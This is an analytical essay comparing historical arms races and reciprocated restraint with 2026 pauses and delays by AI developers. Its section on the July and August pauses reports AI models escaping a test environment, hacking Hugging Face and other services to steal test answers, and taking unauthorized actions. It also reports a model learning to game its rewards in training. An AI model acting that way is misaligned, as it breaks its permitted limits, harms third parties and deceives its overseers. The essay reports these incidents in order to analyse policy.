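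How strongly a rival responds matters as much as whether it responds. In the 1930s the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races as two states that each respond to the other's arms. If each builds up to a fixed 50 units plus half of what its rival has, both settle at 100. If A then cuts its fixed part by 15, A ends at 80 and B at 90. A's arms fall by more than 15 because B reduces its arms too, and A responds to that reduction. If each instead has a fixed part of 90 and adds only a tenth of what its rival has, both again settle at 100, but the same cut leaves A at about 85 and B at about 98, so A makes almost all of the reduction.

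In practice, states' replies seem to have been nearer the weak end. Goldstein's later work on the United States and China found that states return "less than a tit for a tat". His formal analysis suggests that a partial reply can sustain cooperation almost as well as a full one, provided both states value the future enough. Leng's study of military crises, as summarized by Crescenzi and colleagues, found that states reciprocated coercion more strongly than cooperation. But according to the review, Lebovic's *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2003) found that both superpowers tolerated more hostility before retaliating if their rival had recently cooperated. Past restraint may therefore make a rival slower to retaliate when something goes wrong.

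Even steady reciprocity need not improve relations, since rivals can reciprocate hostile acts as well as cooperative ones. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) studied 12 pairs of states and other parties and found that nearly all those in sustained conflict reciprocated, but this didn't predict whether their relations would improve in the long run.

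All these studies measure only what journalists could report, which limits what they can show about arms races. Such data record the Soviet Union's signing of the biological weapons convention as cooperation but omit the secret expansion of its biological weapons program that followed.

### What separated reciprocity from exploitation

The rival's own interest in stopping explains the six cases better than visibility does. In 1922, 1963 and 1991, the rival had begun to find the weapons or the tests more trouble than they were worth, at least if the other side stopped too. The Soviet Union matched the 1991 withdrawals even though neither side could verify them. In 1985 the United States still wanted to test, and it ignored Gorbachev's test halt even though the halt was among the easiest to check. The payoffs decided whether the first reply was restraint, much as they do in the models and in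 the laboratory.

What a rival could see mattered more for how long restraint lasted. The battleship limits held for 14 years because a breach would have taken years to bring an advantage, and rivals would have seen it in the meantime. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium collapsed without useful warning because a state could prepare in secret and test within days. The useful comparison is therefore between the time a breach takes to bring an advantage and the time a rival needs to discover it and catch up. In the biological weapons case, discovery took so long that the threat of a response could not have deterred anyone.

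Limits also pushed competition into whatever they didn't cover. The battleship treaty moved some of it into cruisers and carriers, and the test ban moved nearly all nuclear testing underground. Rivals could see these shifts and negotiate again, as they did over cruisers in 1930. After 1972, however, the Soviet biological weapons programme moved behind a civilian front, which made the ban on those weapons far more dangerous to trust. AI training resembles the biological case more than the naval one, since a company can train a model in a building that looks the same whatever happens inside. A pause that covers only the largest training runs might likewise move effort into smaller runs or better algorithms.

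Six cases can't establish these conditions, because five yes-or-no differences between cases can combine in 32 ways and history has supplied only a handful of them. The cases also aren't independent. Five involve the same two rivals, three concern nuclear tests, and the Soviet breach of 1961 helped shape what Washington demanded in 1963 and refused in 1985. All six are famous because something dramatic followed, so quiet concessions that nobody answered are probably missing. The cases are more useful for ruling things out. Rivals did not reliably imitate public restraint, even when they could check it, and the lack of inspections did not prevent a fast reply when both sides wanted the same thing.

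## Arms races in which the gap between rivals was revealed or hidden

In the models described earlier, close rivals cut corners once they know they are close, and a follower may give up once it knows it is far behind. Several arms races offer a rough test of these predictions, because governments acted on estimates of the gap that later evidence proved right or wrong. When a leader shows its advantage, the follower must choose between trying to catch up and giving up. When a follower's weakness becomes public, the leader can relax or press its advantage, and the follower loses any protection its rival's doubts gave it. A follower that pretends to be ahead hopes to deter its rival, but may frighten it into a real build-up.

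### The German battleships of 1909

Before the First World War, Britain relied on having more dreadnoughts than Germany. These were a new type of large warship that had made older battleships obsolete. Germany set its building schedule by law, so the gap was fairly easy to forecast. Then, in the autumn of 1908, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German shipyards already had orders for ships they were not due to start until April 1909.

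*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) describes how the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, checked this report. It sent Sir Trevor Dawson, an arms company executive, to look at German shipyards. When one in Danzig turned him away, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship had begun. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now feared there would be 17, and possibly 21, but Germany had 10 by that date.

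The reports of early orders were accurate. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts ahead of schedule, saying he wanted a better price. The British wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. The Admiralty knew a lot about Germany's shipyards and gun factories but little about its cumbersome procurement or its late deliveries of armour plate. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship.

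Tirpitz also said, truthfully, that the two ships would not be ready early. British officials did not believe him, because he had denied ordering ships in advance. Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. According to the campaign site Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, the 1909 budget provided for four at once and four more if the fears about Germany proved justified. The government went ahead with the second four that July, by which time it was also citing dreadnoughts planned by Austria-Hungary and Italy. In Hansard (1911), the record of Parliament, a member asked the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, why Britain would complete 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 16, when in March 1909 McKenna had publicly corrected his forecast of German building.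 McKenna replied that the answer was too long for question time.

Germany got a slightly better price on two ships but helped provoke Britain into building four extra dreadnoughts. The scare probably affected the timing of British building more than the outcome of the race, since Britain was determined to stay ahead anyway. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) counts 45 British dreadnoughts in service or under construction when war began, against 26 German.

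### A German bomb that was not close

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build one first. They knew very little about German progress. In early 1942 the German army judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. German scientists never got a reactor to work, and by common estimates Germany spent about a thousandth of what the Americans did. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, took 0.4 percent of US economic output by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

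The physics was uncertain at first too. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once scientists had narrowed this range, the United States spent far more and, in the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues, became less careful. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some scientists kept worrying until the first test.

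In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, above all the war against Japan. Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to take up the question of atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Knowing this in 1939 might have prevented the project, but by late 1944 it made little difference.

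Secrecy worked better against some rivals than others. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies learned much more, which probably sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two.

### Leads that everyone could see

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 left no doubt about the American lead. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Being second was still worth a great deal, because a state with a few bombs of its own could deter an attack. The Soviet programme took serious risks to save time, and its first plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into a river that villagers used for drinking water. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most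 likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

The roles reversed on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Each side had known that the other was working on one, but American officials had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. In December, as the Americans tried to catch up, their Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad. An army rocket put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

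The public launch of Sputnik supported quite different estimates of how far behind the United States was. The first American satellite followed less than four months later. The gap looked wider when judged by weight, since Sputnik weighed about 84 kilograms and the American satellite about 14. In another sense it was narrower, because the US Army had flown a similar rocket in 1956 and could probably have launched a satellite earlier if the government had let it try.

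Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, report that the United States responded to Sputnik by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and expanding science education. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, adds that it increased funding for two missile programmes already under way, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on its space agency. A leader that shows its lead may therefore lose it sooner, particularly if its rival is richer and had not been trying very hard.

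### Khrushchev's missile bluff

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated this achievement in February 1959, when he falsely announced that Soviet factories were mass-producing such missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but so cumbersome that the government deployed only a handful and waited for a better design.

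American analysts had little evidence to check his claims against. In November 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces this figure to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA analysts showed that the bombers did not exist, the US Air Force applied the same number to missiles. *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958) placed the most dangerous years of this "missile gap" between 1960 and 1964.

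A CIA history in the same collection compares the official forecast of February 1960 with what the Soviet Union later turned out to have:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Official forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The air force, which would get the most money if the Soviets had many missiles, gave the highest estimates of how many they would have. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), later forecasts made in 1960 for the middle of 1961 ranged from 50 missiles (the army and navy) to 200 (the air force), with the CIA at 150. The British Admiralty had been more cautious about sources with a stake in the answer. When the manager of an arms firm warned it in 1906 that a German gun factory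 was expanding, it wanted confirmation from someone unbiased.

Khrushchev knew how far behind he was in missiles. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali explained that in late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and rely on missiles that would take years to arrive. He bluffed about his strength because he feared that the United States would exploit the delay. Another panellist, John Prados, pointed out that a Soviet spy in the Pentagon had access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could find out whether the Americans believed him.

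Disproving the bluff was difficult because it meant showing that missiles were absent from a very large country. Spy planes had photographed only part of it when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful American spy satellite took more usable pictures than all 24 spy plane flights together. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his British and American handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June, the official American estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September, satellite coverage was much better, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number at 10 to 25. The air force dissented, estimating about 50.

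The bluff gained Khrushchev some prestige, but it also strengthened the case for building more American missiles. By 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had roughly a thousand. This buildup was only partly a response to the bluff. The United States had given its first ICBM top priority in 1955, before Khrushchev began to boast, and it would have wanted missiles anyway. The boasts also helped bring American missiles to Europe, according to Morgan, and Khrushchev came to resent the ones in Turkey in particular.

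### The exposure of Soviet weakness

Some American officials knew early in 1961 that their country was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had reached that conclusion by February or March. Gilpatric may have dated this a little too early, since official estimates of Soviet missiles were still far too high in June. But McNamara did tell reporters at the time that there was no missile gap, which embarrassed President Kennedy, who had campaigned on it.

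On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric made the American lead official in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the excerpts printed in TIME's *Our Real Strength*, he listed American forces, including 600 heavy bombers. He also said that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could still strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He gave no count of Soviet missiles and let listeners draw their own conclusions.

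In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric gave two reasons for the speech. The administration wanted to deter Khrushchev from forcing a crisis over Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to accept a strategy that relied less on nuclear weapons. Gilpatric found that the speech made his talks with allied ministers easier. Its effect on Berlin is harder to judge, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement there four days before the speech.

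The United States did not slow down once it knew it was ahead. The same speech promised faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The air force had at first asked for several thousand Minutemen and later for 2,000. McNamara and Gilpatric recommended 1,000, which they considered restrained. Gilpatric explained the air force's demands partly by its rivalry with the navy, which had the Polaris, and better information about the Soviet Union could do little to ease that rivalry.

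Seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, though historians disagree about whether the speech contributed. The missile balance was a possible motive. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, but State Department analysts estimated that he had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. He planned to send 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers able to hit American territory. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that Soviet leaders were far from willing to accept strategic inferiority and would try to offset it without matching American numbers.

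Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason for placing missiles there. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. In his memoirs Khrushchev added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Prologue Magazine reports that McNamara thought they did not change the strategic balance at all, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Gilpatric, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called them an important tactical step but not a major strategic one. These officials were judging the missiles' effect, though, and Khrushchev may have expected more from them than McNamara did.

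Khrushchev already knew how weak his forces were, but the speech showed him, and everyone who had believed him, that the Americans knew too. This was already partly known, because a newspaper columnist had leaked the revised estimate in September. The weakness was probably a stronger motive than the announcement, and it would have remained if Gilpatric had kept quiet. The speech may still have made a quick remedy more urgent, because Khrushchev could no longer hide the problem while his engineers worked on it. A private message might have deterred him from action over Berlin with less damage to his reputation, but it would not have reassured the allies.

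Exposure did not lead to an immediate surge in Soviet ICBMs. A later State Department document records that all 18 ICBM sites identified by autumn 1963 had been started before December 1961. The analysts attributed the interruption mainly to technical trouble with the new missiles. The larger build-up came afterwards, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

### South Africa's hidden bombs

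South Africa secretly built six nuclear fission bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, dismantled them, and admitted to them only in 1993. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa avoided an arms race because secrecy kept its rivals from knowing how far behind they were. They mistakenly describe the first bomb, from 1979, as thermonuclear, a more complex type.

Outsiders had strong grounds to suspect that South Africa had a secret nuclear weapons program, though they lacked proof and an exact count of the weapons. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and pressure from both superpowers and France made South Africa call off its preparations. Two years later an American satellite detected a flash over the southern ocean that many experts think was a nuclear test, though they disagree about whose it was. The United States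 had also cut off nuclear fuel because South Africa refused inspections.

It is also unclear who would have raced against South Africa. None of the neighbouring states it was fighting or threatening could have built a bomb in those years, and the superpowers were so far ahead that six bombs did not affect their arsenals. Secrecy probably protected South Africa from harsher sanctions, but that is different from preventing an arms race. The government gave up the bombs when the war in Angola was ending and Soviet and Cuban influence in the region was receding, so its reasons had little to do with how visible its programme was.

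### Testing a table of historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by the size of the gap between rivals and by whether the rivals' capabilities were public. For each combination, they judge how much risk the lagging state took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low (South Africa) | High (ICBM race) |
| **Public information** | High (space race) | Low (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

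In their model, a weak state takes more risks when it can't see how far behind it is, and close rivals take more risks when they can see that they are close. The pattern matches the model, though historians would probably dispute something in every cell.

South Africa was not close to any capable leader. In the ICBM race, the supposed laggard was the United States, which was ahead by 1961 at the latest and perhaps from 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as the laggard because Americans believed it was behind. They suggest that the Soviet Union could have prevented the race by backing up its claims about its missiles, but it had nothing to back them up with. Many Americans believed the claims anyway and demanded more missiles in response.

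The space race does fit the idea that a visible, narrow gap leads to haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as evidence of danger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. Two accidents in 1967 would be better evidence. A fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a new spacecraft that had failed in every uncrewed test. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the space race was probably less risky than many other races.

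The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an agreement with about 190 members, not a race. Its members get access to civilian nuclear technology, accept inspections and risk punishment if they cheat, so their restraint has several explanations besides the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as states that could have built bombs but chose not to race. But both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither joined the treaty until the 1990s. Before joining, they became more open with each other and, in 1991, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities.

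In the model, risk is the chance of an accident caused by skimping on safety, but most of the evidence for the table concerns how fast states built weapons or whether they built any. Building a thousand missiles carefully would therefore count as a dangerous race in the table but not in the model.

With one example per cell and no stated rule for choosing them, the table can illustrate the model but hardly test it. Other cases in this history fit less well if they are sorted in the same way, by what the state believed at the time:

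| State | What it believed | Risk expected from the table | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1909 | Secret reports suggested a close rival | Low | Ordered four extra dreadnoughts |
| United States, 1942 | Secret guesses suggested a close rival | Low | Built the bomb at full speed |
| Soviet Union, 1945 | It was publicly far behind | Low | Rushed to build a bomb |
| Soviet Union, 1962 | It was publicly far behind | Low | Sent missiles to Cuba |

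Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that a state with a secret estimate of its rival's strength acts as if the information were public. Britain in 1909 and the United States in 1942 would then move to the cell for close rivals with public information, where the model predicts high risk. But the Americans also had secret estimates in the ICBM race, so that case would move to the cell for distant rivals with public information. The model predicts low risk there, so the case would no longer fit. Neither way of sorting the cases makes the two Soviet examples fit the model.

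These cases best support the prediction about close rivals. Britain, the United States during the war and the United States after Sputnik all sped up when they thought a rival was close or had just edged ahead. The cases give much less support to the prediction that a distant follower calms down. The Soviet Union in 1945 and 1962, and the United States when it believed in the missile gap, thought they were well behind and hurried to catch up. Neither country thought the race was lost, because a late bomb or missile would still protect its owner. Whether followers in an AI race would give up may likewise depend less on the size of the gap they see than on whether coming second is still worth something.

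## What AI developers have revealed, and how rivals responded

During 2026 the leading American AI developers announced several pauses, delays and limited releases. A rival could endorse such a step by agreeing that the industry should slow down, or match it by slowing its own work somewhat. Endorsements usually came within days. Matching actions were rarer and smaller, and most had another plausible cause.

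### Promises that depend on rivals

Demis Hassabis said he supported a joint pause at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Amodei said at the same forum that he too would prefer slower progress, but that rival powers were building the technology about as fast and nobody could enforce a deal with them. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could settle it. Neither remark committed a company to anything. Outsiders could only watch what the two companies did next, and both kept releasing models.

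In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risk of catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

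Some commitments now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic promises to follow certain recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are too. TIME reported in February that the company would also delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

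By catching up, a rival can cancel the promise that depends on Anthropic having a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the promise would lapse when the race was closest and most dangerous. Outsiders can read the policy, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. The promise to do what others do has a different weakness, because if every developer made it, each could wait for the rest, as firms do in *Racing to Ruin* when none will stop first.

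*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people responsible for the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The essay concedes that the company had let people believe it was committed to pausing even if others did not. Rivals may therefore have lost less assurance in February than it seemed.

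OpenAI did not drop its own promise in response. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an August letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI and Meta that both had promised in 2025 to stop development at a "critical" level of risk. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had invoked that threshold for one of its models.

### A limited release and a call for a pause

On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, but it did not put the model on general sale. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), about 40 organizations, including Microsoft and Google, got access at first, and about 150 from 2 June.

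Outsiders could check this restraint better than most of what followed. Anyone could see that the model was not for sale, and the organizations with access, including one direct competitor, could test it. But Anthropic had held back only the sale of the model, which its own staff were already using. Rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had made a large advance, which gave them a reason to hurry.

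By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first. The similarity may reflect US government intervention as well as imitation. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. A rival would have trouble telling such cases from voluntary restraint.

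Anthropic did not disclose some of its restraint that spring until 31 August, so rivals could not reciprocate it before then. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed that the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it had also imposed a freeze of roughly a month on changes to its production environments for reinforcement learning (RL), a method that trains models by trial and error. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

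On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, with verification. The Fudan analysis concludes that the call received little substantive response, and notes that Google and Meta released new products that week. But Google's release came on 3 June, a day before the call, so it wasn't a reply. Anthropic's own release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June is better evidence of how little changed.

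### The pauses of July and August

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked four other services. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about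 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

A second slowdown concerned Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

Outsiders could check little of this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that two independent testing organizations published analyses of the Hugging Face breach, but an analysis of the breach doesn't confirm that training stopped. The White House confirmed only that OpenAI had told it of plans to delay Astra's release. The public could see when the model came out. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*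 that OpenAI had launched Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy demand, so the launch came at most five weeks after the company announced the slowdown.

OpenAI expected its rivals to keep advancing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters on 18 August that it had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

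On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, but it did not require them to do anything.

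Rivals matched OpenAI's disclosure more clearly than its pause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI revealed the breach. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real systems. Anthropic has confirmed that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. Meta reported similar escapes after an internal review, according to Sanders's letter. Admitting a failure is probably easier once a rival has done so, and it does little to help competitors build better models.

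Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's slowdown by arguing, in a 186-page report on 14 August, that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as publicly diverging. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work.

By Anthropic's account, that pause was narrower than Fortune reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote in Fortune on 2 September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal tests, and suspended the higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's account includes no halt to pretraining, the initial stage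 in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Anthropic probably wasn't copying OpenAI. Its pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August, so it probably began before OpenAI gave its detailed account on 18 August, although Altman had mentioned a pause in training in late July. Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, credited the employees' statement instead. Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, so Meta had apparently announced none by then, despite its own incidents and the public examples of OpenAI and Anthropic.

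Anthropic also kept releasing models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 weeks after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had recorded 19 unauthorized actions in its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. However, Anthropic also signed an agreement that gave METR more access to the earlier incidents, letting it examine transcripts and interview staff for eight weeks.

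### Two essays and a six-week delay

Leaders of both companies argued for slower development in September. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui. The title of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, sums up the company's position. That month, OpenAI also delayed some training after a security failure.

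In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that by 30 November the company had begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

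The second essay, on 30 November, announced the delay in pretraining. Outsiders cannot check when a training run would otherwise have begun, so they have to take the length of the delay on trust. Rojas adds that the technical staff Anthropic moved to safety work came from the teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought such sacrifices made this more than a delay.

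The size of the concession depends on how one measures it. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean moderating how soon developers reach a given level of capability. By that measure, the group's median estimate is a delay of two to three days, less than 2 percent of even a six-month lead. In Kydd's model, a concession this small would prove little about the company's motives, because an exploiter could also make it without losing much.

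OpenAI replied in writing the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Rivals have had less than a week to respond, so it is still unclear whether they will match the delay.

Chinese developers barely feature in this exchange. The companies named in reports of the July statement were all American or, like Google DeepMind, American-owned. The Fudan analysis, which came from a university rather than a developer, questioned whether a pause would work at all. It argued that laboratories could claim to have slowed down while continuing in private data centres, and that thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement. The American and Chinese governments have gone a little further. Amodei praised White House steps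 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn of the other's accidents but would not slow AI development in either country.

The table separates what rivals said from what they did.

| Act in 2026 | What outsiders could check | Rivals' words | Rivals' comparable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks, January | Only later behaviour | Mutual sympathy | None known |
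| Anthropic's policy revision, February | The text, but not how Anthropic judges its lead | Little direct response | OpenAI invoked its own threshold in August |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April | That it was not on sale, and what it could do | Criticism of Anthropic's warnings | Limited releases, partly because of government intervention |
| OpenAI's pauses, July and August | Astra's release date | Anthropic denied needing a pause | Anthropic paused some tests and training after its own incidents |
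| Employees' statement, July | Names and numbers of signatories | Endorsement within hours | None required |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Whether outside evaluators started work | Altman backed auditors and standards | OpenAI delayed some training after its own incident |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Very little about the training schedule | OpenAI proposed standards the same day | Too early to tell |

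### What developers revealed about their capabilities

A company that reveals its progress may provoke a different response from one that shows it has slowed down. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated the computing cost of the final training run for R1's base model at less than $6 million. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as expected.

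American developers did not slow down. Altman called the new competition invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, and let free users try it. But the company had said in December that this model would arrive around the end of January, so the date is not evidence of acceleration. Nor is much of the spending announced around then. OpenAI and its partners presented a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres the day after R1 came out, and they could hardly have devised it in a day.

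Amodei argued that month that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's existing trend, and that the release made chip export controls more important. The case loosely fits the prediction that close rivals compete harder when they learn how close they are. It better supports the weaker claim that news of a narrow gap did not make the leaders more cautious.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) revealed how fast Anthropic was progressing rather than how advanced it was. Rivals learned on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the material could speed up other developers' progress.

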